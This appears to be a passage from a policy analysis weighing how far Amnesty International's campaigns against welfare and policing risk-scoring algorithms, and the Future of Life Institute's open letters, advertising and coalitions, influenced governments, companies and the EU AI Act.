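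The practice continued after the Dutch government fell. In 2023 journalists investigated an algorithm that selected students for checks on their housing grants, and Amnesty later published its own report, which found discrimination. In June 2026 Amnesty was still objecting to a model that the foreign ministry used to assess visa applicants.

Amnesty did more of the original work in Denmark. Its 2024 report *Coded Injustice* examined Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the agency that pays most Danish benefits. UDK combines records on millions of residents, including their citizenship, housing and family relationships, and uses models to flag possible fraud. Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system* names two of the models, "Really Single" and "Model Abroad". Amnesty International UK summarised the finding as a risk of discrimination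 against migrants, disabled people and others, which is a weaker finding than a measurement of how much more often the models wrongly flagged these groups.

Amnesty also suggested that the system amounted to social scoring, which the EU AI Act prohibits. According to Scottish Legal News' *Denmark*, UDK rejected this but didn't adequately explain why. In June 2026, Amnesty still described the models as in use.

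The French evidence is stronger because campaigners could read the code. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, gives recipients a score between zero and one, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code and found that being unemployed, having a low income, living in a poor neighbourhood and working while disabled all raised a person's score. In October 2024 La Quadrature led 15 organisations, including Amnesty, in asking France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

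CNAF published the code of its current model in January 2026. The claimants had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects, and they submitted it to the court. The lawsuit is a plausible cause of this gain in transparency, but Amnesty was a supporting member of a coalition it did not lead. Amnesty reported no ruling in its June 2026 account of the case.

Sweden is the only country where an agency withdrew a system after an investigation that Amnesty had supported. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* examined whom the Social Insurance Agency's fraud model had flagged and found that it disproportionately selected women, people on low incomes, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or had parents who were. Amnesty called for the agency to stop using the model in November 2024. Sweden's data protection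 authority opened an investigation after the journalists published, and the agency stopped using the model.

The sequence suggests that publicity and a regulator with legal powers both mattered. It is much weaker evidence of Amnesty's influence, because the journalists would probably have published without Amnesty. Four cases are too few for a general rule, but they fit Schattschneider's argument that widening a conflict helps only if a public authority is strong enough to intervene.

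### The 2026 call to ban risk profiling

Amnesty turned these cases into a general argument in *Automating Suspicion*, published on 11 June 2026. The report draws on 133 peer-reviewed publications and consultations with nine academic experts, but includes no new investigations of cases of people affected. Amnesty also looked for studies with more favourable findings on prediction, which makes the review more credible than a collection of scandals.

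Amnesty's legal argument starts from unequal treatment. Even if an agency deletes ethnicity from its data, spending patterns, living arrangements or missed medical appointments can act as proxies for it. If the model then treats groups differently, human rights law requires the state to show a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty argues that the state should have to show that acting on the predictions reduces fraud or crime, not just that they have a higher detection rate than random checks. It found little published evidence of such reductions. It considers human review an inadequate safeguard, partly because the system has already singled a person out by the time an official looks at the file.

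In the earlier example, Amnesty would therefore say that catching the extra 60 frauds cannot justify suspicion that falls mostly on a few groups. A government could accept that the burden is unequal and still prefer the model, arguing that public money is limited and that random checks also burden innocent people. The disagreement is partly about facts, but mostly about how much unequal treatment a state may accept for the sake of efficiency.

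Australia's Robodebt scheme explains why Amnesty wants to ban simple rules as well as AI. Robodebt wrongly accused about 400,000 people. It used fixed rules to compare welfare recipients' reported income with other records, so a ban on machine learning alone would not have covered it.

Spain's VioGén is a harder case for Amnesty. Police use it to estimate whether a man who has abused a woman will do so again. Amnesty cites an assessment that its performance was "reasonable", with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.8. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen repeat offender above a randomly chosen man who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But according to a leaked document, 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had received a low or unspecified risk score. A 2014 study also found that officers left the automatic score unchanged 95% of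 the time.

These failures are a good reason to distrust the scores. But Amnesty's proposed ban covers all risk assessment in law enforcement, including tools meant to protect victims. The arguments against scoring benefit claimants don't settle whether women would be safer without VioGén, because that depends on what the police would do instead.

### Education

Amnesty and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration in 2018. It applied existing human rights law to machine learning, setting out how governments and companies should prevent these systems from discriminating and how people harmed by them should get a remedy. The declaration was not legally binding, but it gave campaigners a common text to cite.

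Amnesty's more practical educational work includes free online human rights courses and its 2025 toolkit for investigating public algorithms. The French and Swedish cases show why such training could be valuable, since both depended on outsiders who could obtain and understand technical evidence. But both investigations came before the toolkit, so they can't count as its results. Download and enrolment figures would only measure reach. Better evidence would be a change in a system after an investigation by people who had learned their methods from Amnesty.

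### Demands and outcomes

The dates below are those of Amnesty's demand or report, and the last column rates the evidence that Amnesty itself made a difference.

| Date | Demand | Outcome | Evidence for Amnesty's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Governments and companies should prevent discrimination by machine learning | A declaration with no binding force | Weak |
| September 2020 | New York police should release surveillance records | Court order in 2022 and first findings in November 2025 | Strong, shared with S.T.O.P. and its lawyers |
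| January 2021 | New York should ban police facial recognition | No ban by November 2025; two city measures had majority sponsorship | Weak, because many groups campaigned |
| October 2021 | Dutch authorities should end discriminatory risk scoring | The cabinet had already resigned; other profiling continued | None for the resignation |
| October 2024 | France should stop scoring benefit recipients | CNAF published its code in January 2026 | Moderate for the coalition, weak for Amnesty alone |
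| November 2024 | Denmark should ban "foreign affiliation" data in fraud scoring | UDK rejected the social scoring charge; models still in use in June 2026 | Strong for the investigation, but no change to explain |
| November 2024 | Sweden should stop using its fraud model | The agency withdrew it | Weak; journalists led and a regulator intervened |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | Police Scotland should drop live facial recognition | Still under assessment in autumn 2026; one objective renamed | Weak for the delay, moderate for the new name |
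| June 2026 | All states should ban risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration | Too early to judge | None yet |

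## The Future of Life Institute's open letters and advertising

FLI's founders were worried about machines that didn't exist yet, so they had no victims to put forward and turned to scientists instead. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, FLI published an open letter calling for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. Signing was easy because FLI wasn't asking anyone to stop doing anything. Musk also gave FLI $10 million for research grants, so it could fund some of the research it had called for.

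At a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. According to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, these stress compliance with existing laws and human rights, and global standards to prevent an arms race. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 5,720 signatories, including Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018. The principles didn't prevent a race, and six years after the conference FLI was accusing the leading companies of being in one.

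FLI still brings experts together. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project of meetings and reports on how AI affects other global risks, according to its project partner, the Federation of American Scientists (2026). But since 2023 most of its best-known campaigns have addressed the public.

### The pause letter

FLI dated its next big letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They were supposed to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. Musk signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FLI's list now shows 31,810 signatories, while a paper from that spring gives more than 50,000. Fake signatures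 in the first days may explain some of the difference.

No laboratory paused, so the letter failed to achieve what FLI had asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Many signatories had aims other than a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. A large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with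 almost every line".

The sample is small, and about three-quarters of those contacted didn't take part. The interviews also took place after the letter had become famous, when it was tempting to say that attention had been the goal all along. Still, the answers make it hard to count every one of the tens of thousands of signatures as support for a moratorium.

Attention followed the letter, and within weeks FLI's newsletter *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023) listed several official responses. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) added White House safety commitments and a British AI summit. The case for crediting the letter is much stronger for some of these developments than for others.

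| What followed in 2023 | Connection to the letter | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on the most general AI models and for a global summit | Direct: they were responding to the letter | The Parliament was already working on the AI Act |
| The heads of three international standards bodies urged companies and civil society to help write technical standards | They cited the letter | Such bodies want people to join their work anyway |
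| A US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from experts | Senators and witnesses discussed the letter | The hearing was about AI in defence |
| Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Only that the letter came first | ChatGPT, and White House meetings with the companies |
| Britain held a summit on AI safety in November | The twelve parliamentarians had asked for a summit, though not a British one | The prime minister met the heads of three AI companies in May |

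The first row is the best evidence for FLI's influence, since the politicians themselves made the connection. The last two rows matter more but are much harder to credit to the letter. Public worry about AI could have produced both, in which case FLI's influence depends on how much of that worry it caused.

### The letter or ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. The increase began around the launch, almost four months before the letter.

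The researchers then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 317 a month after the launch. So roughly four-fifths of the increase came from growth in the number of articles about AI, and the rest from a change in what journalists wrote.

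The letter could have contributed to both parts. Its influence seems most likely in the sentences about warnings, whose share of all labels roughly tripled. Two people also read samples of danger-related sentences and found that the share describing broad or unspecified threats from AI had about doubled, and such descriptions sound like the letter's language.

But only the last ten weeks of the study period came after the letter, and other prominent warnings came in those same weeks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI researchers, left Google and began warning about the technology. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ryazanov and colleagues split their data at ChatGPT's launch and make no claim about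 causes, so their figures can't be used to separate the letter's effect from the effects of these events. A weekly count of warnings from February to May would come closer to separating them.

Axios judged that the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". This is a journalist's impression, but it fits the sequence of events better than either extreme. ChatGPT had already made AI a major public issue, and FLI then gave worried people a concrete demand to argue about. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT opened the policy window and FLI had a solution ready, but governments chose other solutions. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter and now runs FLI, dismissed the White House commitments as "not nearly up to the task". He told Axios that the British summit was the best hope for slowing AI down, a much softer goal than a six-month halt. He also hoped Congress would pass an AI law in 2024,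 but it didn't.

The letter may also have done some damage. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. If so, the damage wasn't permanent, or other things outweighed it. In 2026, AI companies, including Anthropic, were publicly discussing a pause, and more than 1,000 employees of such companies asked for the option of a slowdown, according to newsletters from the Future of Life Institute. By then they had far more capable systems to worry about, so the change in attitude can't be attributed to a letter from three years earlier.

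### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025, FLI's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end date. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement didn't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

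The signatories came from a much wider range of backgrounds than those of the early letters. Bengio and Hinton were among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*.

This demand is easier to support than the pause letter's, but compliance is harder to check. By September 2023 anyone could see that the laboratories had ignored the pause, whereas a company could train ever stronger models for years and maintain that none of them was superintelligence.

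In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill closely matches FLI's two demands, but it is still far from becoming law. Both politicians were already receptive, and Hall and Deardorff would warn against treating their support as evidence that FLI persuaded them. Drafts of the bill, or emails about it, would show whether FLI supplied any of the content.

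### Protect What's Human

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a full-page advertisement urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Newsom vetoed it. FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, which began on 9 February 2026, is much larger. According to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), FLI said it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

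The campaign has no signatories and makes a loose demand for "common-sense safety standards" at state and federal level. FLI's published script is about hands that build, teach and care, and about machines that can't take pride in a day's work. It doesn't mention extinction. FLI launched the campaign with a statement from Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Like Amnesty, FLI was putting forward a person with a documented loss.

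The change of message makes tactical sense. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The campaign is broadly consistent with Kollman's finding that groups tend to go public on popular positions.

The sum is modest for what the campaign is trying to do. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that about $1.2 million went to television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina. That is around 11 cents for each of the state's 11 million residents. Public First Action, another group campaigning for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Companies and investors opposed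 to regulation were also spending heavily.

FLI's choice of states makes the effect of its advertisements hard to measure. Several of the states were already considering AI laws, and FLI said that large majorities in all five supported regulation. A new law in Michigan would therefore be weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because Michigan might have passed it anyway. FLI could have advertised in randomly chosen media markets within each state and compared calls to legislators, or public opinion, in those markets with the same measure in the markets it left out. FLI would have learned far more from this than from a count of viewers, at little extra cost.

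After the midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". Kleinman credited voters' anger at AI companies and didn't claim that FLI's advertising had swung any race. This was sensible, since voters had also heard from candidates, richer campaign groups and neighbours who opposed a data centre.

### The declaration and the Assembly

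While FLI was preparing the advertisements, it was building a coalition. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 political, religious and labour leaders in a New Orleans hotel. The invitations were so secret that guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a republished report from The Verge.

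The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes its 33 principles, which include labels that tell people when they are talking to a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

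Some principles are specific enough to become bills, but others, such as sharing AI's benefits broadly, would be hard for anyone to oppose. The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, in the words of the declaration published by the Future of Life Institute. This wording probably made the coalition possible, but it also means a legislator can't assume that a union and an evangelical group on the list want the same law.

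The Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September showed the limits of the agreement. It was a political rally and conference attended by several hundred people, not a citizens' assembly with participants chosen by lot. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon told the audience that Congress would be too slow and that the president would have to do it.

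In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, turnout and unity were the features of a protest that most affected politicians. FLI's event had a small turnout but an unusual kind of unity. A senator who sees Sanders and Bannon on one stage learns that she may not lose votes in either party by supporting AI regulation. But the participants disagreed on the details that a law would have to specify.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The timing suggests that the event gave her an occasion to do so, but it doesn't show that she changed her mind. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill earlier that month, so it can't be a result of the event. Project Liberty, one of the declaration's supporters, announced a coalition of more than 50 organisations on the day of the Assembly (*50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for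 Pro-Human AI*, 2026). That is a sign of growth within the movement, not of influence outside it.

### Grading companies and helping Florida

FLI has also tried to change what companies do without waiting for a law. Its AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024, gives leading AI companies letter grades. A panel of outside experts uses public documents and the companies' answers to a survey to grade them in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

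The graders are independent of the companies but not always of FLI's wider cause. Russell, who has served on the panel, signed both the pause letter and the Pro-Human Declaration. A company graded D could fairly mention this, but it would still have to explain the evidence FLI publishes for the grade.

The clearest response from companies is still that five of them answered the survey for the first time in 2025, giving the graders information that might otherwise stay private. Several companies have published safety frameworks since the first index, but the index may not be the reason. Many had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the index existed, and California has since required it of the largest developers. FLI also reported in December 2025 that the top performers were pulling further ahead, whereas the gap would probably shrink if low grades were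 embarrassing the worst companies into improving.

FLI has a better claim to have affected official practice in Florida. On 9 March 2026 it announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). The partnership was to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting AI harms. The governor's order named FLI as the partner, so there is little doubt about its role.

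It's also a good example of lobbying as a subsidy. DeSantis had proposed his own AI legislation in December 2025, so he didn't need persuading, and FLI could offer expertise that his agencies may have lacked. The products are modest, and their value depends on whether counsellors use the training and whether the state uses the reports. If it does, the form could eventually give FLI a large file of documented cases, which Amnesty has and FLI mostly lacks.

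### What critics say

The pause letter drew its sharpest criticism from people who also wanted AI companies controlled. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it "dripping with #Aihype", according to Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*. The argument is that warnings about godlike machines are free advertising, because they lead investors and customers to think the product is very powerful. Bender and others also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms companies are causing now, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

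FLI replies to the first charge that it is concerned with what AI systems can do, which doesn't depend on their being conscious or malevolent. It can add that companies don't usually advertise by calling for a halt to production. This is a good answer about FLI's own motives, but it doesn't rule out the side effect, because a firm can reject the pause and still benefit from the suggestion that its systems are powerful. Musk's position is also awkward, because a pause at OpenAI would have given a new competitor time to catch up.

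On the second charge, FLI says it cares about both kinds of harm. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposing three US policies against current and future harms, and its 2026 campaigns are mostly about children and jobs. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences about specific misuses such as fraud helped drive the growth in news coverage of AI's dangers, alongside vaguer threats, so the vaguer threats don't seem to have simply crowded out present harms in the news. Present harms may still have received less attention elsewhere, such as in legislators' schedules or foundations' budgets, which a count of news sentences doesn't measure.

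The newer campaigns invite nearly the opposite complaint. Someone who supports FLI because of an advertisement about honest work may not know that FLI's main fear is human extinction. FLI could answer that the same rules would help with both concerns. This is plausible for some rules, such as independent safety testing, but much less clear for a ban on superintelligence.

Critics also suspect that large donors set the agenda. Musk paid for FLI's first research grants, and in 2023 the EU's lobbying register listed his foundation as one of FLI's main funders. FLI says it is independent of AI companies and of its largest donor, Vitalik Buterin. Even if that is true, a rich donor can shape public debate without giving orders, just by choosing which existing organisation's message to amplify. Groups that worry about welfare algorithms have found no comparable donor and can't afford television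 advertising in five states.

The most influential objection in Washington is that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Aguirre answered in 2023 that China already required companies to get approval before releasing chatbots, and that this proved a government can slow AI down if it wants to. He thought it "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role in the British summit. He also told Axios that a race towards fundamental disruption may not be worth winning.

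Aguirre's example shows that Beijing will delay a product it can't control politically, but not that it would stop training stronger models, which is what FLI wanted from the laboratories. A pause in America alone would reduce any American lead, and whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models are. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of military and economic power has good reason to want to build superintelligence first, but someone who expects a real chance of catastrophe whichever country builds it has little. A treaty would satisfy both if each country could check the other's compliance, but Sanders and Bannon couldn't agree on whether to seek one.

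## What campaigners won and lost in the EU AI Act

Amnesty and FLI both lobbied on the EU AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December and adopted the final text in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants or agencies use to decide who gets benefits.

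Because the institutions published their versions, outsiders can follow a demand from one stage to the next. Campaigners made these four, among many others:

| Demand | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features) | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions | Ban on all live use in public places; searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's approval | Close to the Commission's version, with more safeguards |
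| Make users of high-risk systems assess whom they could harm | No such duty | Duty for nearly all users, public and private | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Involve affected people in those assessments | No such duty | Included in the assessment | No binding duty |
| Regulate general-purpose AI models | No specific rules | Risk and transparency duties for developers of "foundation models" | Transparency duties for most developers, risk duties only for the most powerful models |

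Campaigners clearly gained on two of the four demands compared with the 2021 proposal, but they lost ground on all four compared with the Parliament's position. The second comparison is harsh, since national governments also had to agree to the Act.

### What organisations wanted in 2020

From February to June 2020, about a year before it proposed the Act, the Commission consulted on a White Paper setting out options for a future law and received 1,216 replies. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) excludes private citizens, respondents from outside the EU and those who hadn't identified themselves. That leaves 505 organisations, about 40% of them companies or business associations.

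The organisations had rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The scale ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged the answers into a concern score and a strictness score, then estimated typical scores for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
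|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Businesses were less worried than NGOs and wanted looser rules, but the gaps were only 0.68 and 0.54 points, respectively, on a scale with a range of four points. The gaps were wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies and other businesses wanted about equally strict rules.

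The study measures what organisations wanted, not whether they influenced the law. It may also understate their disagreement, because NGOs' scores were already near the top of the scale, which couldn't show how much further they wanted to go, and because none of the six requirements was a ban. A company and an NGO could both give human oversight a 5 and still disagree for three years about facial recognition.

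*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared 326 position papers from the same consultation with the final Act. Lake used keyword rules to sort the papers' policy claims by theme, grouped the papers into six clusters, and measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes matched the White Paper and then the Act. From the White Paper to the Act, similarity fell most for the industry cluster and least for a cluster focused on technical governance, with the rights cluster in between.

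Lake suggests that demands survive when officials can turn them into enforceable procedures, regardless of who made the demands. This plausibly explains why an impact assessment did better than a broad appeal to human dignity. But it's poor evidence that industry lost, because his method detects what a text is about, not which side it takes. An Act with long exceptions to a facial recognition ban could look very similar to a paper demanding the ban. Lake also warns against treating similarity as influence.

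### Reclaim Your Face

Campaigners against facial recognition tried to use a European Citizens' Initiative, one of the few formal routes that the EU gives its citizens. Organisers must collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven countries, to make the Commission consider proposing a law. On 7 January 2021, the European Commission (2021) registered an initiative calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The coalition behind it, Reclaim Your Face, included European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and had Amnesty as a partner.

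The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of the million it needed, and nearly 30,000 of them came from Germany. In Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!*, the organisers blamed the pandemic and their own refusal to use targeted advertising on social media, which they regarded as a form of surveillance. All six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used targeted advertising, but about 90 had started, so most failed regardless of their stance on it.

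The Parliament moved towards the campaign's demand anyway. In October 2021, when the initiative had about 61,000 signatures, members adopted a non-binding report calling for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard*, groups in the campaign had helped defeat an attempt, led mainly by centre-right members, to weaken the report. In May 2022 the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, backed a wider ban, and a year later the full chamber voted for one.

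The number of signatures can't have impressed many politicians. If the campaign influenced them, it probably did so through its coalition and direct lobbying. In Wouters and Walgrave's terms, the campaign lacked numbers but could show unity, since its 76 organisations included football supporters, trade unionists and Roma groups. Coalition members met key parliamentarians, published articles and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations before the two negotiators announced their support.

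This sequence comes from the campaign's own account, and its claim to be the "most politically powerful ECI ever" comes from an anonymous insider at an EU advisory body. Many politicians were also receptive from the start. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, 116 members of the Parliament had already written to demand action, according to Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed*. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban that June, and a politician might well give their view more weight than a petition. The campaign probably helped, but nobody has shown that the Parliament would have voted differently without it.

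Some of the coalition's national results are easier to credit to its members. The Italian and Greek data protection authorities each imposed a €20 million fine on Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on photographs from the internet, in response to complaints from coalition members or people working with them.

In Brussels the campaign faced opposition from national governments. In July 2023, at the start of the trilogues, thirteen organisations including Amnesty drafted a statement, *EU Trilogues*, that about 150 groups supported. *EU Trilogues* called for a ban on both live and retrospective identification in public places, "by all actors, without exception", and asked negotiators to reject exceptions that the Council had added for police, migration authorities and national security.

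Governments kept most of those exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition for purposes such as finding missing people and stopping terrorist attacks, if a court or independent authority approves. They may also search recordings afterwards under weaker conditions. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Jakubowska, Noori, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2024), the coalition's own assessment, concluded that the Act would legalise some live uses for the first time in the EU. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, but police and border guards still may. The governments whose police wanted the technology also had to approve the law, so companies are unlikely to have caused this defeat.

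### The rights assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a check of whom an AI system could harm and how, made before an organisation uses the system. The Commission's proposal didn't require one. In November 2021 Amnesty and more than a hundred other groups issued *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement that EDRi coordinated, according to Computer Weekly. In 2022 members of the coalition wrote amendments, including one on the duties of organisations that use AI systems. Hall and Deardorff would call this a subsidy, because it gave friendly parliamentarians text they could table.

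The Parliament added the impact assessment to its position in June 2023. That September, more than 60 organisations wrote to defend it, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI*. It remained in the text after the trilogues. Jakubowska and colleagues write that the coalition "successfully convinced EU institutions" that it was needed. They make a similar claim about the requirement that public authorities register their high-risk systems in an EU database.

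The case for crediting the coalition is fairly good. Campaigners asked for an assessment requirement that wasn't in the proposal and drafted wording for it, and the final law included a version of it. But EU data protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, so lawmakers could have thought of extending the idea themselves.

The coalition won a narrower assessment requirement than it wanted. It had asked for all users of high-risk systems to make assessments, but a private company that uses AI to reject job applicants normally doesn't have to. Users who are covered must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs. According to Jakubowska and colleagues, they have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. Police and migration authorities don't even have to publish a summary of their assessments,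 although Amnesty's cases suggest that outside scrutiny matters a great deal in policing and migration.

Late in the talks, negotiators also cut the requirement to involve affected people and civil society. The final Act says only that users could consult them, and says so in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. A welfare agency can therefore assess a system for scoring claimants without consulting any of them. Its staff may not know what a wrong fraud flag does to a family, which is the kind of harm the assessment is supposed to find. Defenders of the cut could argue that small organisations would struggle to run a consultation for every system, and that it's often unclear who speaks for the people affected.

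The coalition doesn't identify who removed the requirement. Companies were lobbying against the assessments in general, but the trilogues were closed, so it is hard to link this cut to any one of them.

### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so their developers were effectively exempt from several requirements, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. A developer could sell a model to hundreds of businesses and leave each of them responsible for what the model did.

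FLI worked on this gap early. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published in May, made recommendations for four articles of the Act. That October it joined nine other groups, including EDRi and Access Now, in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The ten groups argued that customers can't fix a flaw inside a model they didn't build, so developers should have to manage risks, document their work and test for accuracy.

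Both documents came before ChatGPT, so FLI wasn't just reacting to the news. The Parliament and the Council had also already proposed provisions on such systems, as the October letter acknowledged. In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that would apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to them but left the details to the Commission.

ChatGPT made the question urgent. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. A month later both were among the twelve parliamentarians who responded to FLI's pause letter. The position Parliament adopted in June was milder. Article 28b required developers of foundation models (Parliament's term for the most widely adaptable models) to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, but it didn't treat every such model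 as high-risk.

Companies had lobbied heavily in those months. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Two-thirds were with businesses and trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings were with industry and 12 were with civil society. Google alone had ten. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the negotiators' four-column format, with its own wording in the last column. Few NGOs had the resources to produce anything similar.

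Meeting counts measure access, and a politician can meet Google ten times without agreeing with it. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it. Still, its reports include documents it obtained from governments, which others can check.

The American companies had been making their case since before ChatGPT, and the Parliament still voted for Article 28b. Two European start-ups may have been more persuasive. Mistral AI had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The German company Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times in six months. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers argued for regulating applications of AI instead of the models, and that the German government took up this argument. By November 2023 France, Germany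 and Italy were resisting binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron and said afterwards that he could "say something one week" and hear it announced the next. This is unusually direct testimony, although a founder may exaggerate his influence. Macron and the German government also wanted strong national AI companies for their own reasons. The start-ups were probably lobbying governments that were already receptive, but they could supply arguments and a patriotic cause that Google couldn't. This fits Gorwa and colleagues' point that American companies have fewer European jobs to bargain with.

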